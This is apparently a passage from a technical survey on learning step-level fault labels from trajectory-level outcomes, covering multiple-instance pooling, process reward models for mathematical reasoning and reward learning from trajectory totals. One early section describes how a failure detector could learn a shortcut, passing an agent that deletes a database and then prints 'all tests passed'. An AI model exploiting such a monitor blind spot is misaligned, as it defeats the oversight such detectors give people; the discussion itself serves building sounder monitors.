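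Four of the five networks (MI-Net, attention pooling, TransMIL and GNN-MIL) had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test, so they ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. The fifth, the Hopfield network, never learned the training data, so its test AUC of 0.488 doesn't show what it would have relied on. An older and less popular network, mi-Net, passed the test with maximum pooling. MI-SVM, mi-SVM and CausalMIL, a newer network that infers a label for each instance, also passed.

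For agents, the easy point could be the message "all tests passed". If it appears in every successful trajectory, a network can learn to predict failure whenever the message is absent. Such a network would pass an agent that deletes the database and then prints the message. It would also be useless for diagnosis, because it predicts failure from a missing step rather than from any step in the trajectory. Raff and Holt mention a related attack in which criminals add harmless content to malicious software to get it past a detector.

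Sometimes an agent fails because of a step it didn't take, such as saving its work. The standard assumption is then wrong for the task, and a network that does not make that assumption may predict better.

Two further tests used bags that are positive only if they contain two different kinds of point. This resembles the case of the agent that changes its working directory and then deletes everything in it. One test included the same kind of misleading easy point as before. The other put 35 to 40 points of one kind in each negative test bag, instead of one or two, to check whether a network that should detect both kinds was only counting points. The table gives the AUC on the test data.

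| Network | Standard assumption | Two kinds needed, with easy point | Two kinds needed, with changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

mi-Net was built for the standard assumption, so its low scores in the last two columns are not a design flaw. A model can also pass a test without being sound. A support-vector method that gives every instance its bag's label passed the first test with an AUC of 0.998, although it ignores the standard assumption by design. Raff and Holt compare their tests to software tests, which can reveal a bug but can't prove that there are none.

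Engineers can run a similar check on their own logs by inserting a harmless message typical of successes into some failed trajectories and seeing whether the predicted probability of failure drops. If it does, the network treats the message as evidence that nothing went wrong elsewhere.

### Jang and Kwon's conditions for learning about instances

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, tried to determine theoretically which pooling designs can learn about single instances. They call an algorithm learnable for instances if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on bags and its error at every instance position are each within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for the rules it can express. They assume that the algorithm can learn to classify bags.

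Their main condition links the lowest possible errors at the two levels. If $R$ is the error on bags and $R_t$ the error on the instance in position $t$, then

$$\inf R = \sum_t \alpha_t \inf R_t$$

where the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. When the instances are independent, their condition is a plain sum without weights. They also derive a requirement that is easier to check, namely that the prediction for an instance must not draw on information from outside that instance unless this adds nothing to what the instance's own features could express.

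| Pooling design | Instances independent | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum or average of predictions | learnable | not learnable |
| Maximum or average of features | not learnable | not learnable |
| Attention | not learnable | not learnable |
| Conjunctive | learnable | learnable |

By the same reasoning, Jang and Kwon rule out networks that mix information about position or earlier instances into the features they classify, but allow such information in the attention weights.

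In one set of experiments, each bag contained ten handwritten digits, and its label depended on which digits occurred together. For example, a bag with both a 3 and a 5 had one label, and a bag with a 1 but no 7 had another. Attention pooling had an AUC of 0.95 for bags but only 0.73 for single digits, and TransMIL had 0.96 for bags but only 0.54 for single digits. Conjunctive pooling had 0.95 for both. On artificial time series, using a recurrent network only for the attention weights raised the score for ranking time points from 0.676 to 0.714, while using it only for the predictions lowered the score to 0.523.

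The experiments are good evidence that a model can predict bags accurately while predicting instances poorly. They are weaker evidence for the general case of the theorem. The digits in each bag were drawn at random, so the experiments tested labels that depend on combinations, not steps that influence one another. The combination rules also put maximum pooling at a disadvantage because they depart from the standard assumption.

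### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network with conjunctive pooling will find the faulty steps, partly because of how it defines the error on an instance. In Jang and Kwon's definition, the training data pair each instance with its bag's label. In the earlier example with 100 independent steps and a 5% fault rate, 99.4% of clean steps come from failed trajectories, so the best prediction of the trajectory label from a clean step is always failure. A network that flagged every step would be optimal by this definition, though wrong about 95% of the steps.

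The proof also has gaps. For conjunctive pooling, it equates the loss of the weighted prediction with the weighted sum of the losses for each instance, which is not true of the logarithmic loss used in the experiments. Suppose a failed trajectory has two equally weighted steps with fault probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The combined prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69, but the separate losses average 1.20. A low loss on trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on steps.

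The proof for the general case relies on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which requires a limit on how much each instance can change the total. Jang and Kwon use average errors in place of these limits and then argue that training makes the averages nearly zero, which comes close to assuming that the learning has succeeded.

A proof about pooling cannot make the bad step identifiable if the trajectory labels do not distinguish it from other steps. For example, if reading a configuration file and deleting a database always occur together, a conjunctive network can put nearly all its attention on the reading and still predict every trajectory's label correctly.

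Conjunctive pooling can also learn the shortcut that Raff and Holt tested for. For example, the network could give "all tests passed" a fault probability of 0 and a weight of 0.98 whenever it appears, and give every other step a fault probability of 1. The predicted probability of failure would then be 0.02 if the message is present and 1 if it is absent.

In the negative results, "not learnable" means only that no guarantee covers all cases. A network without such a guarantee may still do well on suitable data. For example, a model in the software package *milearn* (2025) learned from bags of handwritten digits that were positive if they contained a chosen digit. It classified 96% of bags correctly and picked out the chosen digit with 99% accuracy.

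The requirement to ignore outside information is a poor fit for agents, because their steps often can't be judged without context. An engineer can work around this by including the context in the instance, but this weakens coverage.

*LadderMIL* (2025) uses Jang and Kwon's requirement to argue that its own network can learn about instances. But they present it as a necessary condition, so meeting it does not prove that a network will label instances correctly.

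### Estimating the error on steps

A guarantee about the true step labels needs assumptions about the data as well as the network. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, obtained one by assuming that instances are independent and that the share of clean instances, $\pi$, is known. Clean steps in failed trajectories then look just like steps in successful ones. This makes it possible to estimate a classifier's error on steps without a single step label:

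$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(s), 1)\big] + \pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(s), 0) - L(f(s), 1) \mid \text{success}\big]$$

Here $L(f(s), 1)$ is the loss of classifier $f$ on step $s$ if the step is faulty, and $L(f(s), 0)$ is the loss if it is clean. The first term treats every step as faulty, and the second corrects for the clean ones.

Suppose a classifier flags every step that writes outside the project folder. As in the earlier example, these are 6% of all steps and 2% of steps in successful trajectories, and 95% of all steps are clean. If every step were faulty, the classifier would be wrong about the 94% it does not flag. The correction for clean steps is $0.95 \times (0.02 - 0.98) = -0.912$, so the estimated error is $0.94 - 0.912 = 0.028$, or 2.8%. Of all steps, 1.9% are clean but flagged and 0.9% are faulty but missed.

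Peng and Zhang prove that the estimate is right on average and converges as data accumulate, provided the loss has an upper limit. Without that limit, a flexible network can push the estimate far below zero by fitting the successful trajectories too closely. Assuming independence is a bigger problem for agents. If an agent apologises only after an irreparable mistake, the apology never appears in a successful trajectory, so the formula counts it as a faulty step.

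### When the features change during training

Most of these algorithms take the features of a step as given. A network can also learn the features from raw data while it learns to classify bags, but bag labels may provide too little guidance for both tasks. Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space* that learning both together can work badly with attention pooling. They trained networks on bags of 64 photographs, five of which belonged to the class given by the bag's label, and then tested them on single photographs.

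With fixed features from a network trained on another image collection, attention pooling classified 70.0% of photographs correctly with 10 classes and 46.1% with 100. When the features could change during training, accuracy fell to chance in both cases.

Du and colleagues trace part of the problem to how attention learns. Training moves the attention parameters towards the features of any instance whose own prediction agrees with the bag label better than the prediction for the whole bag does. This works if the features stay fixed. If they keep changing, the same instance may soon have quite different features, and the earlier update no longer directs attention to it.

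PSMIL computes attention from each instance's estimated class probabilities instead of its features. It also makes several altered copies of every photograph, combines the network's predictions for them to choose one class, and trains the network to assign that class to every copy. PSMIL reached 88.6% with 10 classes and 70.4% with 100, compared with 92.1% and 71.3% for an ordinary network trained on individually labelled photographs.

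These measurements were made on artificial bags and don't guarantee similar results on other data. Du and colleagues prove that the label they assign to the copies is optimal, but only in the sense that it best matches the network's current predictions. If the network is confidently wrong about a step, the extra training reinforces the mistake. Altered copies are also harder to make when the data are agent steps, because a small change to a command can turn a clean step into a faulty one.

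PSMIL's results on older benchmarks should also be read with caution, because the inputs in the main comparison included the instance labels as an extra feature. Without that feature, its accuracy on one set of animal pictures fell from 94.2% to 73.4%.

For now, an engineer with few trajectories would do better to keep a pre-trained model's features fixed, or at least to check a sample of step labels by hand if training changes the features.

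Such checks are still needed for the more recent model in *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026). The model takes in a collection of labelled bags and predicts the label of a new one, but its training objective contains only bag labels.

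## Chains of mathematical reasoning labelled by their final answer

Mathematics is convenient for testing whether labels on whole trajectories can reveal faulty steps, because a computer can check the final answer and experts can mark the first wrong step. Each trajectory is a chain of reasoning that a language model writes out step by step, and it fails if its final answer is wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a chain, and researchers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions or to train other models.

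Labelling the steps by hand is expensive, so the usual substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a language model completes the chain eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. A ten-step chain needs 80 completions, and the labels can still be wrong because a completion may repair a mistake in the step or make a new one after it.

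Jia and colleagues train a process reward model from final answers alone, without extra completions. Their instances are prefixes of the chain, so once one prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. A five-step chain that first goes wrong at step 2 has the prefix labels 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means the prefix contains an error.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates why the steps after an error are hard to label one by one. If a step calculates $x = 2$ when the right value is 3, the next steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong value.

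### Why maximum pooling collapses

Maximum pooling is the most direct way to apply the standard assumption. Jia and colleagues used it to train the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the 445,000 chains of the Math-Shepherd data set. The model's scores, averaged over 1,024 chains with wrong answers, stayed near zero until the last step, where they rose sharply. Its ability to locate the first error in a chain improved early in training and then collapsed.

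The last prefix is the entire chain, so it is enough to predict the trajectory label, and a model trained with maximum pooling can fit the labels without detecting errors in earlier prefixes. For the five-step chain above, the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same maximum as the true labels 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so both have the same loss. Once the last prefix has the highest score, the loss on a failed chain pushes up only that score. Attention pooling can fail similarly by putting all its weight on the last prefix.

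Zhang and colleagues had seen signs of the same drift in existing process reward models. In many chains, the step that stated the final answer had the lowest correctness score.

### Softmax-weighted pooling

Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average in which higher scores get larger weights. If $p_t$ is the score of the prefix that ends with step $t$, the predicted probability of failure is

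$$\hat p = w_1 p_1 + \cdots + w_T p_T, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\exp(p_1/\alpha) + \cdots + \exp(p_T/\alpha)}$$

The temperature is $\alpha$. The formula approaches maximum pooling as $\alpha$ approaches zero and a plain average as $\alpha$ becomes very large. For example, prefix scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 pool to 0.54 at temperature 1, where the third score has 51% of the weight. At temperature 0.2, the third score has 95% of the weight and the pooled score is 0.87.

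The next table shows the predicted probability of failure for three ways of scoring the five-step chain with its first error at step 2.

| Prefix scores | Maximum | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (last prefix only) | 1 | 0.974 | 0.405 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (true labels) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (every prefix) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With softmax weights, the model predicts this failure better if it flags all four faulty prefixes than if it flags only the last one. The difference is small at temperature 0.2 and large at temperature 1, so training at a higher temperature favours flagging earlier steps more strongly. But flagging the clean first prefix too improves the prediction further. Only successful chains counteract this, because every flag in a successful chain makes the prediction worse.

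### What the theorems require

Jia and colleagues prove two theorems about this method. Both rely on a condition they call the M-Assumption. Let $S$ be any set of clean prefixes that has some chance of appearing in a chain. There must be a single number $M$ such that, for every such set,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the chain fails and contains a prefix from } S)}{\Pr(\text{the chain succeeds and contains a prefix from } S)} \leq M$$

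If $M = 9$, for instance, at least one in ten of the chains containing a given clean prefix must succeed. This is the coverage condition with a minimum rate of $1/(1+M)$.

By the first theorem, if the M-Assumption holds, chains have a maximum length and the temperature is low enough, the true prefix labels achieve the lowest expected loss that any scoring of prefixes can achieve when the learner sees only trajectory labels. Any other scoring that achieves this minimum differs from the true labels only on prefixes that have zero probability. By the second theorem, as the expected loss of a sequence of models approaches the minimum, the probability that a chain contains a prefix whose score differs from its true label by at least any fixed margin falls to zero. Both theorems allow the prefixes to depend on one another in any way.

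The proof requires a temperature below 0.5, and how far below depends on $M$ and the maximum chain length. For chains of up to ten steps, the proof's conditions give a limit of about 0.23 if $M = 1$ and about 0.10 if $M = 9$. Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, so the theorems do not cover those results.

At temperature 1, the true labels may not even minimize the loss. Suppose many five-step chains share a correct first step, and half succeed while the other half go wrong only at the last step. Starting from the true labels, raising the score of the first prefix from 0 to a small number $x$ increases the loss on each success by about $0.20x$ but reduces it on each failure by about $0.22x$. Scoring a correct step as slightly wrong therefore lowers the total loss. At temperature 0.2, the same change increases the loss on both successes and failures.

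Any problem that the model never solves violates the M-Assumption, which Jia and colleagues describe as mild. Every prefix begins with the problem statement, so it can appear only in attempts at that problem. If all of these attempts fail, even a correct first step appears only in failed chains, and no value of $M$ is large enough. Flagging every prefix then gives the lowest loss on these chains, as in the last row of the table.

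Models often fail every attempt at a difficult problem. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, drew eight solutions per problem from a general-purpose 7B model. All eight were wrong for 22% of problems on average across five benchmarks, and for 37% on a benchmark of Olympiad-level problems. Some of these problems are solvable with more attempts, since a model that succeeds one time in ten still fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. But a training set with only a few attempts per problem would still contain no correct solutions to them.

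A trained model may nevertheless score the first steps of an unsolved problem correctly, because its training data included similar steps in problems with successful solutions. The theorems do not cover this generalization, since they describe the ideal minimum, with unlimited data and any scoring allowed. Jia and colleagues point out that the theorems do not show that training reaches this minimum.

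In training, Jia and colleagues also depart from the formula by treating the weights $w_t$ as fixed when they calculate how to change the scores. Otherwise, a failure would push high scores up especially strongly and could push low ones down, so an early wrong guess would reinforce itself.

### Results with final answers as labels

Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench test contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open language models. They solve grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three experts had to agree on the first error in each solution, or agree that there was none.

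The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, the share of flawed chains in which the model locates the first error exactly and the share of flawless chains that it accepts, so a model that never flags an error scores 0.

Jia and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd chains, using only the final answers as labels. The table compares F1 scores for several methods on the same 7B base model. The rival methods Math-Shepherd and PQM use Monte Carlo estimates for steps, while ImplicitPRM uses only final answers.

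| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted pooling | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

Softmax-weighted pooling has the best average, but its lead comes from the two easier sets. PQM does better than it on the two hardest sets, and ImplicitPRM does best on Omni-MATH. On that set, the pooled model accepted 84.6% of the flawless chains but located the first error in only 11.3% of the flawed ones.

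The lead was larger with a smaller base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the average score was 37.6 against 30.9 for the next best method. The 3B version did better than the 7B version on the two hardest sets. On Omni-MATH it located 20.7% of first errors but wrongly flagged about half of the flawless chains.

Human step labels still work much better than Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B base model on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, whose steps people had labelled, and it reached an average F1 of 56.5. The same base model trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged between 28.9 and 40.2, depending on the data.

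Choosing the temperature also required some step labels. The training data had none, so Jia and colleagues tried 20 values from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the one with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, where experts had marked the errors. The score of 48.7 on that part is therefore likely to be somewhat too high. The comparison with PQM and ImplicitPRM is still reasonably fair, because Jia and colleagues set cut-offs for those methods on the same problems. An engineer with only final answers could not have chosen the temperature this way. The choice matters because higher temperatures lowered the score on GSM8K and raised it on the two hardest sets.

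Jia and colleagues also used the scores to choose the best of up to 64 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was right 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next best method and 50.2% for taking the most common answer. Success at choosing solutions is weak evidence of accuracy on individual steps. When Zhang and colleagues chose among eight solutions, their best model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels scored 64.9%. On ProcessBench, however, the Monte Carlo model had an F1 score of only 40.1, compared with 56.5 for the other.

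### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

In ProcessBench, solutions with a wrong answer almost always contained a faulty step. Fewer than 1% of the solutions had a wrong answer but no error that the experts could find, and Zheng and colleagues removed these from the data.

However, the standard assumption often fails for right answers. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26.3% of the solutions with right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

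Chains that reach the right answer despite a mistake are the more harmful kind of label error, because every step in a successful chain is assumed to be correct. Suppose 30% of the chains with a certain mistake still end in the right answer. The best prediction for such a chain is a 70% chance of failure, so a well-trained model scores the mistake as less bad than it should. If most such chains reach the right answer, the model learns to accept the mistake.

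Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To see how the method works without it, they trained on labels that satisfy the standard assumption by construction. They took 30,000 chains from PRM800K, called a chain faulty if human annotators had found any error in it, which was true of half of them, and discarded the step labels. At temperature 0.2, softmax-weighted pooling reached an average F1 of 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to that of a model trained on all the step labels. Without the fixed weights during training, it reached 62.5.

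Clean labels are not the only possible cause of the rise from 40.2 to 64.3, because the new test also used a different base model (Qwen3-4B), different chains and a different temperature. The base model probably matters a good deal, since Zhang and colleagues reached only 56.5 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and human step labels from PRM800K.

The clean-label test may have been easier in another way. Zheng and colleagues note that all the solutions in one part of PRM800K's test set stop at the first error. If the training chains did too, the last prefix was also the first faulty one. A model that reacted only at the last step would have been right on every training chain, so there would have been no collapse to prevent.

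In the same test, softmax-weighted pooling also did better than average, attention and conjunctive pooling. The comparison with conjunctive pooling, the design that Jang and Kwon's theory favours, may be unfair. Jia and colleagues' formula for it divides by the number of steps even though the weights already add up to 1, so the predicted probability of failure for a ten-step chain could never exceed 10%.

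Jia and colleagues then deliberately added label errors by replacing 5% to 20% of the correct chains with faulty ones that kept the label "correct". The average F1 fell from 64.3 to about 62.4 at 5% and 62.0 at 20%, so the method tolerated this much noise well. However, the labels on the hardest problems are noisier than that. Real errors of this kind are also unevenly distributed, and a mistake that usually leads to the right answer is harder to detect than one that occasionally does.

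A further experiment tested the method outside mathematics, on questions from 14 subjects including law, physics and psychology. Jia and colleagues again trained Qwen3-4B, this time on about 67,000 chains whose trajectory labels they derived from existing step labels. Softmax-weighted pooling reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained directly on the step labels. Both models wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the flawless chains.

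The best temperature was 0.03 in that experiment and 1 and 0.2 in the earlier ones, so there is no obvious default. The experiment also does not show how well final answers would work as labels outside mathematics, because the trajectory labels were again correct by construction.

### Chains that correct themselves

A chain may state that 6 × 7 = 44, correct this two lines later and finish with the right answer. Every prefix from the mistake onwards contains an error, but the chain counts as a success, so the maximum of the prefix labels no longer equals the trajectory label.

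Calling a repaired mistake clean instead, as the standard assumption requires, would make the label of the prefix that ends in "44" depend on steps that the prefix does not contain. It would be clean if a later step repaired the mistake and faulty otherwise. From the prefix, a model could at best estimate the chance of a repair, which brings back the weakness of Monte Carlo labels.

Jia and colleagues propose scoring only the reasoning that still stands. They represent it as a graph, with arrows connecting each statement to those it follows from. Retracted statements are removed from the graph, and the rest are written out as an ordinary prefix for the model to score. In the example, the label would rise to 1 at the mistake and return to 0 after the correction. A falling score would show that a step had improved the reasoning.

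This proposal has not been tested experimentally. Using it would require a reliable way to identify which statements in a chain the model has withdrawn and which later statements depended on them. This is hard, especially if the model corrects itself without marking the correction.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) handles such chains by changing the step labels instead. It instructs a language model judge to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it, even if the final answer is right. This keeps the ordinary meaning of "mistake" but violates the standard assumption, because a successful chain can now contain an incorrect step. The labels also depend on the judge detecting the correction.

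### Step labels without pooling

Two other methods from 2026 use a language model's existing knowledge of valid reasoning instead of pooling step scores. The first is TIPS, which Fan and colleagues trained with labels for final answers only. The model reads a solution and writes an analysis of it, followed by a label for every step and a verdict on the final answer. In training, it produces several responses to each solution, and each response receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes every part of the responses with above-average rewards more likely, including the analysis and step labels that led to the verdict.

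With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7. F1 rose from 60.3 to 85.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the version of this model designed for longer reasoning. The improvement depended on the written thoughts. When Fan and colleagues had the first model give only labels, F1 started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 points. Training the same model to solve problems rather than judge solutions also did not help, leaving F1 at 62.8.

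Fan and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the thoughts $Z$ reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \geq H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

Here $R$ is the model's internal representation of the solution before it generates any thoughts, and $D$ is the true verdict. The first term on the right measures how uncertain the verdict is at that stage. The second depends on the error rate $P_e$ of the model's verdicts, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. So if the true verdict is hard to guess at first, the model's verdict is usually right, and the step labels nearly determine the true verdict, then the thoughts must contain information about the steps.

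The bound does not guarantee that the model finds the first wrong step. A verdict has only two values, so the right-hand side cannot exceed 1 bit. A ten-step chain has eleven possibilities for the first error, counting "none", and identifying the correct one can take about 3.5 bits. Thoughts that reveal only whether the chain contains an error can therefore satisfy the bound.

In one experiment by Fan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts became more accurate during training, but its F1 on steps peaked early and then fell. They suggest stopping training when the verdicts no longer improve and the responses start to get shorter, a rule that requires no step labels.

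TIPS was also less effective on a benchmark of tool-using agents, where it raised the share of first errors located correctly from 43.7% to 49.1% for the longer-reasoning 4B model. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to failures without a clearly invalid step, such as a missing action or an unproductive search.

The second method uses no labels at all, not even for final answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus sign after each step that they suppose to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error. They then measure how probable a language model finds these signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

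$$\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model gives a plus probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.4 after the third. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The corresponding probabilities are 0.10 for step 1, 0.16 for step 3 and 0.11 for no error, so step 2 is the best guess.

Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions in sequence, so that earlier solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples for later ones. They then train a copy of the model to choose error positions with high joint scores. The model could trivially get very high scores by giving every solution the same label, such as "no error", so they add a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the solutions in a batch are labelled as having an error at the first step or no error at all.

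After this training, a 14B model had F1 scores of 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench. Without the training, and scoring one solution at a time, the same model had scores of 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. This training can make a model's judgements more consistent, but it includes no outside check on them, so if the model regularly accepts a certain kind of mistake, nothing in the data corrects it.

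The table lists average F1 scores on ProcessBench. The third column gives scores for the same base model used as a judge, without training for this task.

| Method and base model | Labels used in training | F1 as an untrained judge | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted pooling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 445,000 final answers | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Softmax-weighted pooling, Qwen3-4B | 30,000 clean trajectory labels | – | 64.3 |
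| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 3,200 final answers | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 3,200 final answers | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| Unsupervised, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | none | about 37 | about 48 |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods because their base models differ too much. Without further training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did about as well as the pooled model of similar size trained on 30,000 clean labels. But the pooled model takes much less compute to run, because it scores all the steps in a single pass, while the first TIPS model's responses averaged about 1,800 tokens.

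## Control tasks where the label reflects a total or a history

A robot's trip can go more or less badly, whereas a final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong. The robot may brush against an obstacle twice or fifty times on the way to its goal, and each contact adds to the damage. Researchers usually give each step in such tasks a penalty or a reward and judge the trajectory by the sum. The standard assumption does not fit these labels because no single step decides them.

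Two systems drop that assumption but still infer hidden values for steps from labels on larger units. Early and colleagues' 2022 reward models learn from total rewards and let a step's value depend on what came before it. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost for every step from trajectories marked as unsafe, without numerical scores.

### What a numerical total adds

Suppose a delivery robot has three types of step and reports its battery use only for the whole trip.

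| Trip | Forward moves | Turns | Lifts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Trip 2 costs 1 more than trip 3 and has one more turn and one fewer forward move, so a turn costs 1 more than a forward move. Trip 1 then shows that a forward move costs 1 and a turn costs 2, which leaves 5 for a lift.

Each trajectory supplies one linear equation. If trajectory $i$ contains step type $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times, and $c_j$ is the unknown cost of that type, the total is

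$$y_i = n_{i1}c_1 + n_{i2}c_2 + \cdots + n_{ik}c_k$$

With $k$ step types and exact totals, $k$ trajectories determine the cost of each type if their step counts are linearly independent, meaning that no trajectory's counts are a weighted sum of the others'. Any further trajectory can be used to test the model, because its total will usually differ from the predicted one if totals are not sums of fixed step costs.

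Exact totals also make the coverage condition unnecessary. Suppose the robot sounds an alarm only after a collision. With yes-or-no labels, elimination could never rule out the alarm as a cause of failure, since it occurs only in failed trajectories. But if a trip with one collision and one alarm has a total penalty 5 higher than a trip with neither, and a second alarm adds nothing, then the alarm's penalty is 0 and the collision's is 5.

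Labelling trajectories with totals does not always reduce the number needed. Learning the costs of 64 types from totals takes 64 trajectories, because each cost could be anything. In the earlier example, where exactly one type was faulty, 11 yes-or-no labels were enough.

Step types that always occur in the same proportion remain inseparable. If the robot turns twice for every lift, and never otherwise, only the combined cost of a lift and two turns is identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a related ambiguity that can survive even if the learner knows the total for every possible trajectory. Imagine adding 3 to the cost of entering a doorway and subtracting 3 from the cost of leaving it. If every robot that enters also leaves, no total changes. In general, the change to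 a reward for moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with zero for starting states, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Along a whole trajectory these changes cancel. Skalse and colleagues prove that nothing else remains ambiguous, apart from the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. The change makes no difference to which behaviour is best, so it is harmless for training an agent. For an engineer looking for the expensive step, however, it can shift the blame from one side of the doorway to the other.

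Real totals are also noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) estimates step rewards by least squares, which chooses the rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. If each step's reward varies independently between 0 and 1, the total for 100 steps has a standard deviation of up to 5, so one trajectory gives little information about any one step. The paper adds a small penalty for large reward estimates, which guarantees a single answer even when the counts are not independent. But if two step types always occur together and jointly lower the total by 10, the penalized estimate attributes a reduction of about 5 to each, even if one of them has no effect.

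### Rewards that depend on the past

The equations above assume that a step type always contributes the same amount to the total. This is not true of the key-and-treasure task from the first section. In that task, the agent moves around a square for 100 time steps and earns 1 for each step it spends in the treasure zone with the key. The model receives the positions, the actions and the total reward.

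In Early and colleagues' formula for the total, the hidden state $h$ keeps track of the past:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(x_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the recorded state, $a_t$ is the action, and $G$ is the total. In the key task, $h$ starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters the key zone. Training estimates the reward rule $R$ and the update rule $\delta$, both unknown, by minimizing the squared error on the totals.

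All three of the designs they compared use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which updates an internal memory after each step:

- The first design reads the whole trajectory and predicts the total from its final memory. The reward for a step is the difference between the totals it would predict just before and just after that step.
- The second predicts a reward from the memory at every step and adds these up.
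- The third does the same, but the part that predicts the reward also receives the current step directly. The memory then has to hold only what matters from the past.

A fourth network without memory served as a baseline. The table gives the mean squared errors for the key task.

| Design | Error on totals | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
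| Memory, predicts each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory and current step, predicts each step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The first LSTM design predicted totals best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network without memory. (All the step errors in this task are small, probably because most steps have a reward of 0.) The contrast was greater in a second task, where the treasure gives the agent a reward of −1 per time step for the first half of the trajectory and 1 per time step afterwards. The first design had an error of 3.2 on totals, compared with 7.3 for the second design. On step rewards, which are always −1, 0 or 1, its error was 101.8, compared with 0.26. Early and colleagues suggest this is because the first design never calculates step rewards during training.

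Of the other three tasks, one had a treasure zone that moves from side to side, another had a charging zone that gradually raises the value of the treasure, and the last had a spacecraft that must land, wait 50 time steps, then take off and hover. On average over the five tasks, the third design was the most accurate for both totals and step rewards.

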